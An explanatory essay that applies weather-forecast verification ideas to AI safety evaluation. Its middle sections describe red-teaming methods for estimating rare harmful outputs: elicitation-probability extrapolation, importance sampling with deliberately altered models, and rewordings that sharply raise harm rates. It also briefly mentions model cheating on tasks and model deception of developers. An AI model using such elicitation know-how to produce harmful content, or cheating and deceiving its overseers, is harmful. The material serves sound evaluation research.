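In *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, Ebert and Milne (2022) argue that Peirce's 1884 score, H − F (the hit rate minus the false alarm rate), is the only existing skill score that suits rare and severe events. They require a score to correct for lucky guesses, treat the weather as the standard that forecasts have to match, and penalize a miss more than a false alarm.

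The second requirement comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who compared a man shopping from a list with a detective who writes down what the man buys. If the list says butter and the basket contains margarine, the shopper has picked up the wrong item, whereas the detective has written down the wrong one. Forecasters are like the detective. Ebert and Milne therefore want to know what share of tornadoes a forecaster predicted, and object to scores that include the share of predictions that came true.

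They illustrate the third requirement with two forecasters who are each right 505 times out of 511:

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Doolittle's corrected percentage | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.619 | 0.823 |
| Forecaster B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.619 | 0.498 |

If the event is an avalanche, A's mistakes are much less serious than B's, and only H − F reflects that.

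The extremal dependence index seems to meet the same requirements. It is zero for guesswork, uses only H and F, and scores A at 0.92 and B at 0.80. The disagreement is over whether a score should fall as events become rarer. Someone deciding whether to rely on avalanche warnings needs to know that they catch only 16% of avalanches, and H − F is close to that figure. A developer who wants to know whether a new model handles extremes better than the old one may learn more from the index.

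Peirce's score also weights misses against false alarms arbitrarily. For an event with a base rate of 1 in 100,000, one miss would lower the score as much as about 100,000 false alarms, compared with 54 in Finley's data. The weight depends on how rare the event is, not on how much damage it does. Ebert and Milne acknowledge that this would be a drawback for severe events that are common.

### The forecaster's dilemma

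People often start asking about forecasts only after a disaster. If forecasters are judged only on the occasions when disaster struck, they do best by always predicting disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) introduces this statistical problem with a court case from Italy. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter after an earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court upheld the scientists' acquittal three years later.

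They demonstrate it with a simulated quantity that is part predictable and part random, with the random part having twice the variance. One forecaster knows the predictable part and makes the best possible forecast. A second knows only the long-run distribution. The third, an "extremist", knows as much as the first but always adds 2.5, which is two and a half times the quantity's standard deviation. Lerch and colleagues scored all three with the CRPS (the Brier score added up over every threshold), so lower is better:

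| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes only | All cases, high thresholds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best on the extreme cases. Using a proper score doesn't prevent this, because the score stops being proper when cases are chosen by their outcome. Evaluators can safely choose cases by the forecast instead, for example by checking every day on which a forecaster gave at least a 30% chance of a flood.

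The last column shows another remedy, a threshold-weighted score. Let P(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome will exceed z, and let o(z) be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

∫ w(z) [P(z) − o(z)]² dz,

where the weight w(z) is, for instance, 1 above 40°C and 0 below. This score covers every day but only the temperatures that matter. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of exceeding 40°C on a day that reaches 25°C still gets a penalty of 0.09 at that threshold, so crying wolf is expensive. The score remains proper because the evaluator fixes the weights before seeing the weather.

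Threshold weighting can't distinguish two forecasts that differ only below the threshold, and it often leaves very little to compare, as the 0.018 and 0.019 in the table suggest. In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that statistical tests using weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the better forecast than tests using ordinary scores.

### AI forecasts of record-breaking weather

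The dilemma matters for a current argument about AI weather models, which learn from past weather and so might fail when the weather exceeds anything on record. An earlier study found that three AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and did worse the further a record was broken. But each model gave a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes, and even a perfect forecast of that average will be too low on days chosen because they turned out extremely hot.

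Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, ran a fairer test. They compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, over land in 2022. They defined a record as the highest or lowest value since 1979 for a given place and calendar month. They scored all cases, whether or not a record was broken, with a threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). They couldn't use climatology as the baseline, because a forecast based on past frequencies gives a new record zero probability.

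For forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles' scores were 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble's for record heat and 34–41% better for record cold. For forecasts ten days ahead, they were 2–10% better for heat and 9–17% better for cold. Three of the four AI ensembles also scored better for record wind, but the smallest, GenCast-mini, scored 29% worse at two days.

The advantage for heat grew when the researchers raised the threshold further above the old record. When the threshold was two standard deviations above the record, based on how much the month's highest temperature varies from year to year, the AI ensembles were 55% to 62% better at two days. Only 28 cases went that far, and some of them may belong to the same heatwave, so this is limited evidence that the ensembles can predict unprecedented heat.

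Most of the AI ensembles' advantage at that depth came from days without such heat. The physics-based ensemble predicted these extreme records about eight times too often, so the AI ensembles gained by raising fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases where the heat did occur, three of the four AI ensembles had higher penalties than the physics-based ensemble. For record cold at the same depth, however, all four AI ensembles did better on the records that occurred, and Google's WeatherNext 2 roughly halved the penalty.

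Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but someone who wants to know whether a model will predict the next lethal heatwave needs both parts of the score. The results for heat also depend on which dataset supplies the "observed" temperatures. With a different dataset, three of the AI ensembles generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble at the old record, though most outperformed it again at temperatures further beyond the record.

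### What a clean test can rule out

AI evaluators often have no events at all to score. Suppose a failure has probability p in each of n independent conversations. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. After a test with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about

3/n.

If 100,000 conversations contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003%. Sheahan and Carroll use the same calculation to describe what their replays of public conversations could detect. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or higher. A failure at this rate could occur 300 times a day in a service with ten million daily conversations.

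A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 10% chance of appearing in a test of a million. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, an evaluator would need about 30 million. The conversations must also be independent and resemble those the model will have after deployment. If the million conversations are 1,000 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, they may reveal little about how the model will respond to a new prompt.

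No scoring rule can make up for this shortage of evidence. Suppose one evaluator predicts a failure rate of one in a million conversations and another predicts one in ten million. A test of 100,000 conversations is only 9% more likely to show no failures if the second is right, so that result gives almost no reason to prefer either forecast.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

One way to predict failures too rare to show up in a test is to estimate how likely each query is to cause one. A model can reply differently each time it gets the same query, so a query that gets a safe reply today may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it for every query in a test, then use the ten highest values to predict the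 highest value among many more queries.

The prediction relies on a regularity from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, then for many distributions −log Q(n) falls by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 exceeds 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴, so that −log₁₀ Q(n) falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Applying the same factor twice more gives about 0.2% for one query in 10,000 and 1.7% for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore reveal a risk at larger scale even if it produced no harmful replies.

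Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic models by requesting instructions for making 19 dangerous substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

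Although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Forecasts from larger tests were better. When 900 queries were used to make predictions for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence to save computing, although a model could give the same information in many other words. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole replies and checked them for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. However, the forecasts reached at most 10,000 queries, and they were right in only 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the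 time.

None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and the test queries always came from the same source as the queries being predicted. A company that tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion would be extrapolating by a factor of a million, and its users may change their approach after a first attempt fails.

### Making failures more common, then correcting for it

Another approach is importance sampling, in which researchers deliberately produce more failures and then give each one less weight. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model so that it gives harmful replies more often, then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

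Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the altered one once in 20. If the alteration multiplies the probability of every harmful reply by the same factor, each gets a weight of 1/500. A thousand attempts with the altered model would yield about 50 harmful replies, giving an estimate of 50 × (1/500) / 1,000 = 0.0001, which is the original model's correct rate. A thousand attempts with the original model would probably yield none.

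Angell and colleagues showed why judging a model by one reply per request is misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. For both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of requests. But when each model answered every request 10,000 times, at least one reply was harmful for 74% of requests with Llama and 64% with Qwen. Importance sampling matched the rates from these large samples with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

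Rewording a request often changed the estimated risk of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the risk for Llama rose from about one in eight million to 28%, although the new wording asked for the same thing and wasn't designed as an attack. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a very poor forecast for a user who words the request differently.

The researchers also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the 70% must have closely resembled one in the 30%. Predicting the risk of unfamiliar requests would be a harder test.

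Importance sampling can also miss failures. If a model can cause the same harm in two equally likely ways and the altered model produces only one, the estimate will usually be half the true rate, and nothing in the results will reveal the error. If the second way appears once, its enormous weight can make the estimate far too high. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the altered model to make the event more common while limiting how far it departs from the original.

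The researchers tested their method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For the simplest kind of event, at probabilities below one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training was counted. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of 16 of the independent estimates. The results may not carry over to events such as an agent deleting a company's database, because the largest model tested has about 2.6 billion parameters and the researchers chose events whose probabilities could be checked.

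*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no altered model. It pauses the original model partway through its replies, uses signals from inside the model to identify the replies that seem to be heading towards the failure, and devotes more of the remaining computing to those.

### Scoring an estimate of one in a million

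Researchers who compare these methods need a score for very small probabilities. Squared error is nearly useless, since an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million event has an error of only 10⁻¹². A common alternative, for a true probability q and an estimate p, is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

The penalty depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true value. It is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits a safety test, but the penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite. Such estimates are common because a method that finds no failures can only give zero.

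In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) propose a proper score that stays finite for estimates of zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. That choice can change which method scores best. In their tests on very small models, their own method generally did better when both kinds of error were penalized about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more. Evaluators should therefore decide how to weight the two kinds of error before they compare methods.

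### Harms that nobody has seen

All these methods need a definition of the failure. Extrapolation needs a way to measure how close each query comes to producing it, and importance sampling needs a judge that can recognise it in a reply. A thermometer that has never shown 45°C can still measure it, because a record temperature differs from earlier ones only in size. There may be no such measure for a new kind of AI harm. For example, before GPT-5.1 started using its browser as a calculator, no evaluator was estimating how often a model would do that.

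Evaluators can search replies for anything strange, as OpenAI did in its deployment simulations, but the 3/n bound then applies only to failures that the search can detect. A harm that builds up over weeks, or arises when thousands of agents interact, might not be visible in any single reply. Extrapolation is also reliable only if the riskiest queries in the test follow the same pattern as the riskiest ones in use. If the harm depends on an ability or a tool that the tested model lacked, the earlier results may show no sign of it. For such harms, a stated probability is mostly the evaluator's judgement, and a test that finds no failures adds little evidence.

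### Judging evaluators by incidents

When an AI system causes a publicised incident, people naturally ask who had warned about it. Using the answers to rank evaluators would repeat the forecaster's dilemma. Imagine 1,000 releases of AI systems, ten of which lead to a serious incident. A careful evaluator gives 100 of the releases an 8% chance of one and the other 900 a 0.2% chance, and eight of the ten incidents come from the first group. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

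| Evaluator | The ten incidents only | All 1,000 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.88 | 0.0094 |
| Says 90% every time | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Says 1% every time | 0.98 | 0.0099 |

The evaluator who always predicts disaster scores by far the best if we count only the releases that led to incidents. Over all the releases, the careful evaluator scores best, but only slightly better than someone who always gives the base rate. The extremal dependence index shows the careful evaluator's skill more clearly. If we treat the 100 riskier releases as warnings, the hit rate is 80%, the false alarm rate is 9% and the index is 0.83.

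Lerch and colleagues found that the forecaster's dilemma disappears when outcomes are highly predictable. An incident can therefore still count against an evaluator if an ordinary test would have exposed the fault, but not if the failure was unforeseeable.

Incidents can also show that a forecast was too low. Suppose an evaluator predicted at most one failure per ten million conversations, and investigators confirm 100 failures among 100 million. The predicted rate implies at most about ten, so the forecast was too low, and any unreported failures would make the error larger. But a list of incidents can't show that a forecast was too high, because the missing failures might have gone unnoticed.

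## What counts as the true outcome, and who keeps the record?

A rain gauge in Leeds can show whether it rained there. But nobody has an instrument three kilometres above every part of the Pacific, so meteorologists often check forecasts against an analysis, an estimate of the whole atmosphere's state at one moment. Weather centres typically make a new analysis every six hours by combining millions of observations with a short forecast from their own computer model. The analysis fills the gaps between instruments, but it also contains some of the model's errors.

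A reanalysis does the same for past decades, using one system throughout. Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a reanalysis by ECMWF, and researchers often test them against it too. In *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) want standard tests to include real observations as well, though they acknowledge that interpreting those takes expertise.

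### Gaining a day by changing the reference

HealDA is an AI system that makes an analysis directly from observations. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, used it to show how much the choice of reference matters. They compared three sets of humidity forecasts for the 700 hPa level, about 3 km up. One set came from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The other two came from the AI model FourCastNet3, one started from ERA5 and the other from HealDA's analysis.

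With ERA5 as the reference, the first two sets scored about the same. The forecasts that started from HealDA were roughly 18 hours behind, so their 48-hour forecasts were about as accurate as the others' 66-hour forecasts. When the researchers scored the same forecasts against HealDA's analysis instead, all three sets seemed to improve by the equivalent of 12 to 24 hours of lead time. Gupta and colleagues equate a 24-hour improvement with about a decade of traditional model development.

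The reason is that HealDA's humidity analysis is smoother than ERA5. Fine detail is hard to predict, so removing it from the reference removes errors. Suppose two forecasts have the same mean squared error of 4 on the broad pattern of humidity. The real atmosphere also has fine detail, with a variance of 2, that neither forecast predicts. One forecast is smooth, and the other contains equally strong detail in unrelated places:

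| | Detailed reference | Smooth reference |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth forecast | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 |
| Detailed forecast | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

The smooth reference lowers both errors by 2. The comparison is least fair when each centre uses its own analysis, because the smooth forecast then has an error of 4 and the detailed one an error of 8, though they predict the broad pattern equally well. In the extreme case, a centre that used climatology as both its forecast and its analysis would get a perfect score.

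This casts doubt on some published results. Huracan's developers reported that their AI system matched or beat ECMWF's ensemble in most comparisons, with each system checked against its own analysis. The gains were large for temperature and humidity, but Huracan trailed on geopotential. A smooth reference could produce the same pattern. Geopotential consists mostly of broad features, and its scores stayed the same or got slightly worse when Gupta and colleagues switched to HealDA's analysis.

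A centre's own analysis can also hide errors that it shares with the forecast. If a model runs half a degree too warm over the tropics, its analysis will probably be a little too warm there as well, so comparing the two will understate the forecast's error.

Some analyses contain information from after the forecast's official start. ERA5's analyses for midnight and noon UTC use observations from up to nine hours later, while its analyses for 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. use observations from up to three hours later. FourCastNet3's forecasts from the midnight and noon analyses were better than those from the other two by the equivalent of three to six hours. A forecaster working in real time would have had to wait for those observations.

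### Living with an imperfect reference

The US National Hurricane Center checks its forecasts against a "best track", which its staff draw after each storm from all available data. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain that the track is deliberately smooth, so it can be 5 to 10 miles or more from a hurricane's eye even when forecasters knew exactly where the eye was. This difference matters more for the 12-hour forecasts, which had an average error of 20 nautical miles in the Atlantic in 2025, than for the five-day forecasts, which had an average error of 162.

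The center therefore produces both the forecast and the record used to score it. This is probably less of a problem than it sounds. The Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* notes that replacing positions reported in real time with best tracks usually makes only a minor difference to a season's error statistics.

Rainfall in Africa is much harder to measure, because rain gauges are sparse and their number is falling. In *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts separately against three datasets that blend satellite and gauge measurements in different ways, so that one dataset's quirks would not be mistaken for forecast skill. The AI models consistently beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in wet regions, but the ensemble did better in dry, high places.

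### Tests on years the model has seen

A good reference doesn't help if the model was trained on it. Developers of AI weather models often add recent years in a final round of training. An evaluator who tests a model on those years may partly be measuring how much of the data it memorized.

Testing only on years that no model has trained on leaves few years to use. Nath and colleagues tested on 2020 to 2025, although some of their models had trained further on data from 2016 to 2022. They accepted some leakage in return for a larger sample. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that made the opposite choice and tested only on 2024. One year contains few rare events, and testing on 2024 will no longer avoid leakage once future models train on that year too.

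Real-time forecasts avoid the problem, so the 2025 hurricane season is especially good evidence for AI. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble predicted the paths of Atlantic storms 12 to 72 hours ahead slightly better than the center's official forecasts did. The comparison excludes the season's first two storms, for which the AI forecasts weren't available.

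### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

An AI benchmark's reference is usually an answer key or a program that checks the system's work, and both can contain mistakes. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) rechecked questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of its questions contained errors, such as a wrong answer in the key or an unclear question. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked.

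If the answer key is wrong for 6.5% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 93.5%. Such errors hardly matter when models score between 40% and 60%, but they can decide the ranking when all the leading models score above 90%. A score of 97% would be suspicious, because the model must have matched some of the wrong answers, perhaps by memorising them.

Faulty tests and leaked answers can affect the same benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The audit examined 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected working repairs. A model that repaired every fault could therefore still lose up to 16 percentage points. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce the original programmers' repairs for some tasks.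 Because faulty tests lower scores and memorised repairs raise them, nobody can tell from the total score how good a model is.

Evaluators can measure the effect of leakage by writing new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for school arithmetic problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models of the time showed little sign of having memorised the old ones. Unlike meteorologists, who get new test cases free every day, AI evaluators have to pay people to write them and then keep them secret.

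### When the grader is a model

Many AI evaluations have no answer key, and another AI model grades the replies. The grader's errors have a simple effect if they are equally common for every model under test. Let r be the true share of correct answers, H the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured score is

rH + (1 − r)F,

so the grader shrinks the gap between two models by a factor of H − F, which is Peirce's score for the grader. If H is 95% and F is 10%, models with true scores of 80% and 70% get 78% and 69.5%. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 8.5.

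A grader that favours one model can change the ranking. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers from two models, but accepts 20% of wrong answers from the model in its own family and 5% from the other. If the true scores are 70% for the related model and 72% for the other, the measured scores are 72.5% and 69.8%. This resembles checking a weather model against its own analysis, because an error the grader shares with the model looks like a correct answer.

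For rare misbehaviour, a grader's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 break a rule, and a grader catches nine of them but also flags 0.02% of harmless replies. It will report about 29 violations per 100,000. If the true rate doubles, the reported rate rises only to 38, an increase of 31%. An evaluator who knows H and F can undo the distortion by calculating

r = (measured rate − F) / (H − F).

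But to estimate F, people have to check the grader's work. In a sample of 5,000 harmless replies, this grader would make only about one false alarm, which is too few for a reliable correction.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected cheating and how it scored the attempts where it found cheating. Evaluators could publish the result under each plausible rule, much as Nath and colleagues did with their three rainfall datasets, to show how much the result depends on the choice of rule.

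### Agreed scores, every month

Even a good reference is of limited use if each forecaster chooses which results to publish. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, has rules that largely prevent this. Participating centres must score their forecasts daily and submit the results each month, using the variables, regions, lead times and formulas that WMO specifies. All centres use the same climatology and must report any changes to their models.

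ECMWF collects and compares the scores for single forecasts. According to its *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification*, these comparisons help forecasters who use products from several centres and help the centres improve. The Japan Meteorological Agency does the same for ensemble forecasts and publishes the statistics online, as described in its *Guideline on the exchange and use of EPS verification results*.

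For surface weather, centres send separate results for each station. For rain, they send the counts in the contingency table for thresholds of 1, 10 and 50 mm a day, so readers can see how many cases there were. Readers can then combine stations however they like. WMO advises combining places with similar climates, which helps to avoid the false skill that comes from pooling wet and dry places.

The WMO rules still have the weakness that Gupta and colleagues identified, because they tell each centre to check its upper-air forecasts against its own analysis. They also require a check against observations from a common list of weather balloon stations, which gives some protection. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Verification of AI models in Operational Centers* (2025) describes a workshop where checks against a centre's own analysis were one of the topics. The organisers intended the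 workshop to inform a revision of the WMO rules.

### The hurricane center's record

The National Hurricane Center publishes a yearly report on its own forecasts. In 2025 it issued 240 for the Atlantic, each covering up to five days. Its errors in predicting storms' paths were below the five-year average at every lead time, but its errors in predicting their strength were above average. The predicted positions also tended to be too far north-east or east-north-east.

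The center judges how hard the season was to forecast by running a simple model, based on climatology and persistence, on the same storms. That model's errors were up to 4% larger than usual at four and five days, so the storms were slightly harder to predict that far ahead. The center's own errors at four days were still 14% smaller than usual, which suggests that easy storms weren't the reason. Cangialosi and colleagues warn that the simple model is less useful for judging a single storm.

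According to its *Forecast verification* page, the center now keeps and scores its original forecasts even when it revises them. If a storm changes suddenly, forecasters may issue a special advisory between the regular ones. Before 2005, the forecast in that advisory overwrote the original in the database. The center's forecast records go back to 1954, and anyone can download the error of each Atlantic forecast since 1970. With such a long record, the center can show that its errors at one to three days have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades.

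### Physics and AI on common terms

The monthly exchange compares whole forecasting systems, so it can't easily show why one centre does better than another. WP-MIP, the WMO-supported project that tests models on 2024, can separate some of the causes. By July 2026, 11 institutions had contributed 42 sets of forecasts from physics-based models, AI models and hybrids of the two. The models make ten-day forecasts from 122 start dates, three days apart, and the organisers put the results on a common grid.

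Participants can run a model twice, once from their own centre's analysis and once from ECMWF's. All the physics-based models improved when they started from ECMWF's analysis. The German weather service's model became as accurate as ECMWF's own for temperature about 5.5 km up, so the gap between those two had come mainly from the starting analysis.

Some AI models from Canada and the US also improved, but they had trained on ECMWF data, so they might simply work better with similar data. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues plan to check this with a German AI model trained on different data.

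To avoid favouring any centre, the WP-MIP organisers score each forecast against analyses from five centres and give them equal weight. Nobody may change a forecast after submitting it, though centres can add new ones. Because the modellers made the predictions after the weather had happened, and only for a single year, WP-MIP complements the routine record but can't replace it.

AI evaluators could use the same design to separate a model's effect from that of the software around it, by running each model in both its developer's software and a shared program.

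### Evaluators inside AI companies

The closest equivalent to the hurricane center's report for AI systems is OpenAI's check of its GPT-5.4 forecasts. OpenAI ran the check itself, and only for one release. Outside evaluators have recently gained much better access to the companies, which could make independent records possible.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to get access similar to an employee's. Sizov (2026) wrote in a Ukrainian news report that the team has six people, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

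OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. METR had less freedom in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

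None of these terms requires anyone to state a prediction and later compare it with what happened. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Evaluators inside a company can learn things that a table of scores would not reveal, such as whether the company keeps its promises and what problems its staff have noticed. But if they report only their overall judgement of each new model, a reader in 2030 will have no way to calculate how often those judgements were right.

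METR has at least preserved its original judgements. When METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May, it published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original to readers. The hurricane center also keeps its original advisories. However, the claim METR reviewed, that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was "very low", is too vague to score.

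### Incident reports

*New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, summarises two state laws that require AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Both laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage severe risks.

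These laws will produce a record of outcomes, but only of the most serious ones. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident includes deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model inventing citations or deleting a customer's files would usually not qualify. Like other incident records, the reports leave out uneventful use, so they can't show whether a rise in incidents means that AI is becoming less safe or that people are using it more.

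Neither law requires a forecast to compare with the reports. In a safety framework, a company may state which tests it will run and what it will do if a model exceeds a threshold, without giving the expected number of incidents. Outsiders would struggle to match predictions to incidents themselves. Under SB 53, California's emergency services office will publish a yearly summary from 2027, but it will anonymise and combine the reports, so readers may not be able to tell which model was involved in an incident or what its developer had predicted.

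## When is an imperfect forecast worth acting on?

Finley's tornado forecasts were right less often than a constant forecast of "no tornado", but people might still have gained by acting on them. An unnecessary precaution usually costs much less than an unexpected tornado. Peirce recognized this in 1884. His note proposing H − F also gave a formula for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of a weather forecast's economic value.

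### Costs and losses

Meteorologists now usually calculate a forecast's value with the cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces back to the early twentieth century. A user can protect against an event at a cost of C, which they pay whether or not the event occurs. If they don't protect and the event occurs, they lose L. When the event has a probability of p, protecting costs C and not protecting costs pL on average. The user should therefore protect when

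p > C/L.

Suppose a user of Finley's forecasts loses $100 whenever a tornado strikes the district, and can prevent the loss by spending $5 beforehand. Over his 2,803 forecasts, the user's total expense depends on the policy they follow:

| Policy | Calculation | Expense |
|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 51 × 100 | $5,100 |
| Always protect | 2,803 × 5 | $14,015 |
| Protect when Finley forecasts a tornado | 100 × 5 + 23 × 100 | $2,800 |
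| Protect only when a tornado will occur | 51 × 5 | $255 |

Without forecasts, the user's best fixed policy is never to protect. Finley's forecasts save $2,300 compared with that policy, and perfect forecasts would save $4,845. The relative value of a forecast is the first saving divided by the second:

(5,100 − 2,800) / (5,100 − 255) = 0.47.

This is a skill score calculated from money instead of errors. Finley's forecasts saved this user nearly half as much as perfect forecasts would have.

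### Who should have listened to Finley?

Following the forecasts costs 100C + 23L. This is less than the 51L cost of never protecting if C/L is below 28%, and less than the 2,803C cost of always protecting if C/L is above 23/2,703, or about 0.9%. The forecasts help every user whose C/L is between those limits.

The limits are also the chances of a tornado after each of Finley's two kinds of forecast. Someone with a C/L of 40% shouldn't protect even when he forecasts a tornado, and someone with a C/L of 0.5% should protect even when he doesn't. Neither should let the forecasts change what they do, and both would lose money by following them:

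| C/L | Best fixed policy | Relative value of Finley's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Always protect | −0.69 |
| 1% | Always protect | 0.15 |
| 1.8% (the base rate) | Either | 0.52 |
| 5% | Never protect | 0.47 |
| 20% | Never protect | 0.20 |
| 50% | Never protect | −0.86 |

The relative value of the forecasts peaks where C/L equals the base rate, because always protecting and never protecting then cost the same, and a user without a forecast has no reason to prefer either. If o is the base rate and L is 1, the forecasts then save o(1 − o)(H − F) and perfect forecasts save o(1 − o). The relative value is therefore H − F, so Peirce's score is the highest relative value the forecasts can have for any user.

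The −0.86 in the last row is also Finley's skill score when forecasts are measured by percentage correct and compared with always forecasting "no tornado". A false alarm wastes C, and a miss costs L − C more than protecting would have. These losses are equal when C is half of L. Percentage correct weights the two errors equally, so it measures forecasts by their value to a user with a C/L of 50%. Few real users seem to have that ratio. Richardson cites estimates of 1–12% for loading extra fuel on aircraft, 2–5% for orchard owners, 3% for raisin growers and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter.

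### Letting users choose their own threshold

With a yes-or-no forecast, everyone has the same threshold for acting. Richardson examined ECMWF's single forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain, made five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio (C/L) of about 30% got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but those with a ratio below 20% or above 60% got no value. Probabilities from ECMWF's ensemble were more valuable to all users because each could choose the probability at which to act.

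Giving probabilities also removes a reason for forecasters to exaggerate the risk. The guide *Forecast verification*, on the website of the Australian research centre CAWCR, suggests that forecasters may be justified in predicting fog at airports too often, because a miss is so expensive. But if they give an honest 10% chance of fog, an airline with a C/L of 5% can prepare for it and one with a C/L of 20% can ignore it.

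This works only if the probabilities are calibrated. The overconfident forecaster in the Brier score example gave a 10% chance of rain on 60 days, and it rained on 12 of them. A user with a C/L of 15% who trusted this forecast would not protect on those days and would lose 12L, while protecting on all 60 would have cost 9L. Richardson's remedy is to replace the stated 10% with how often it rained after past forecasts of 10%.

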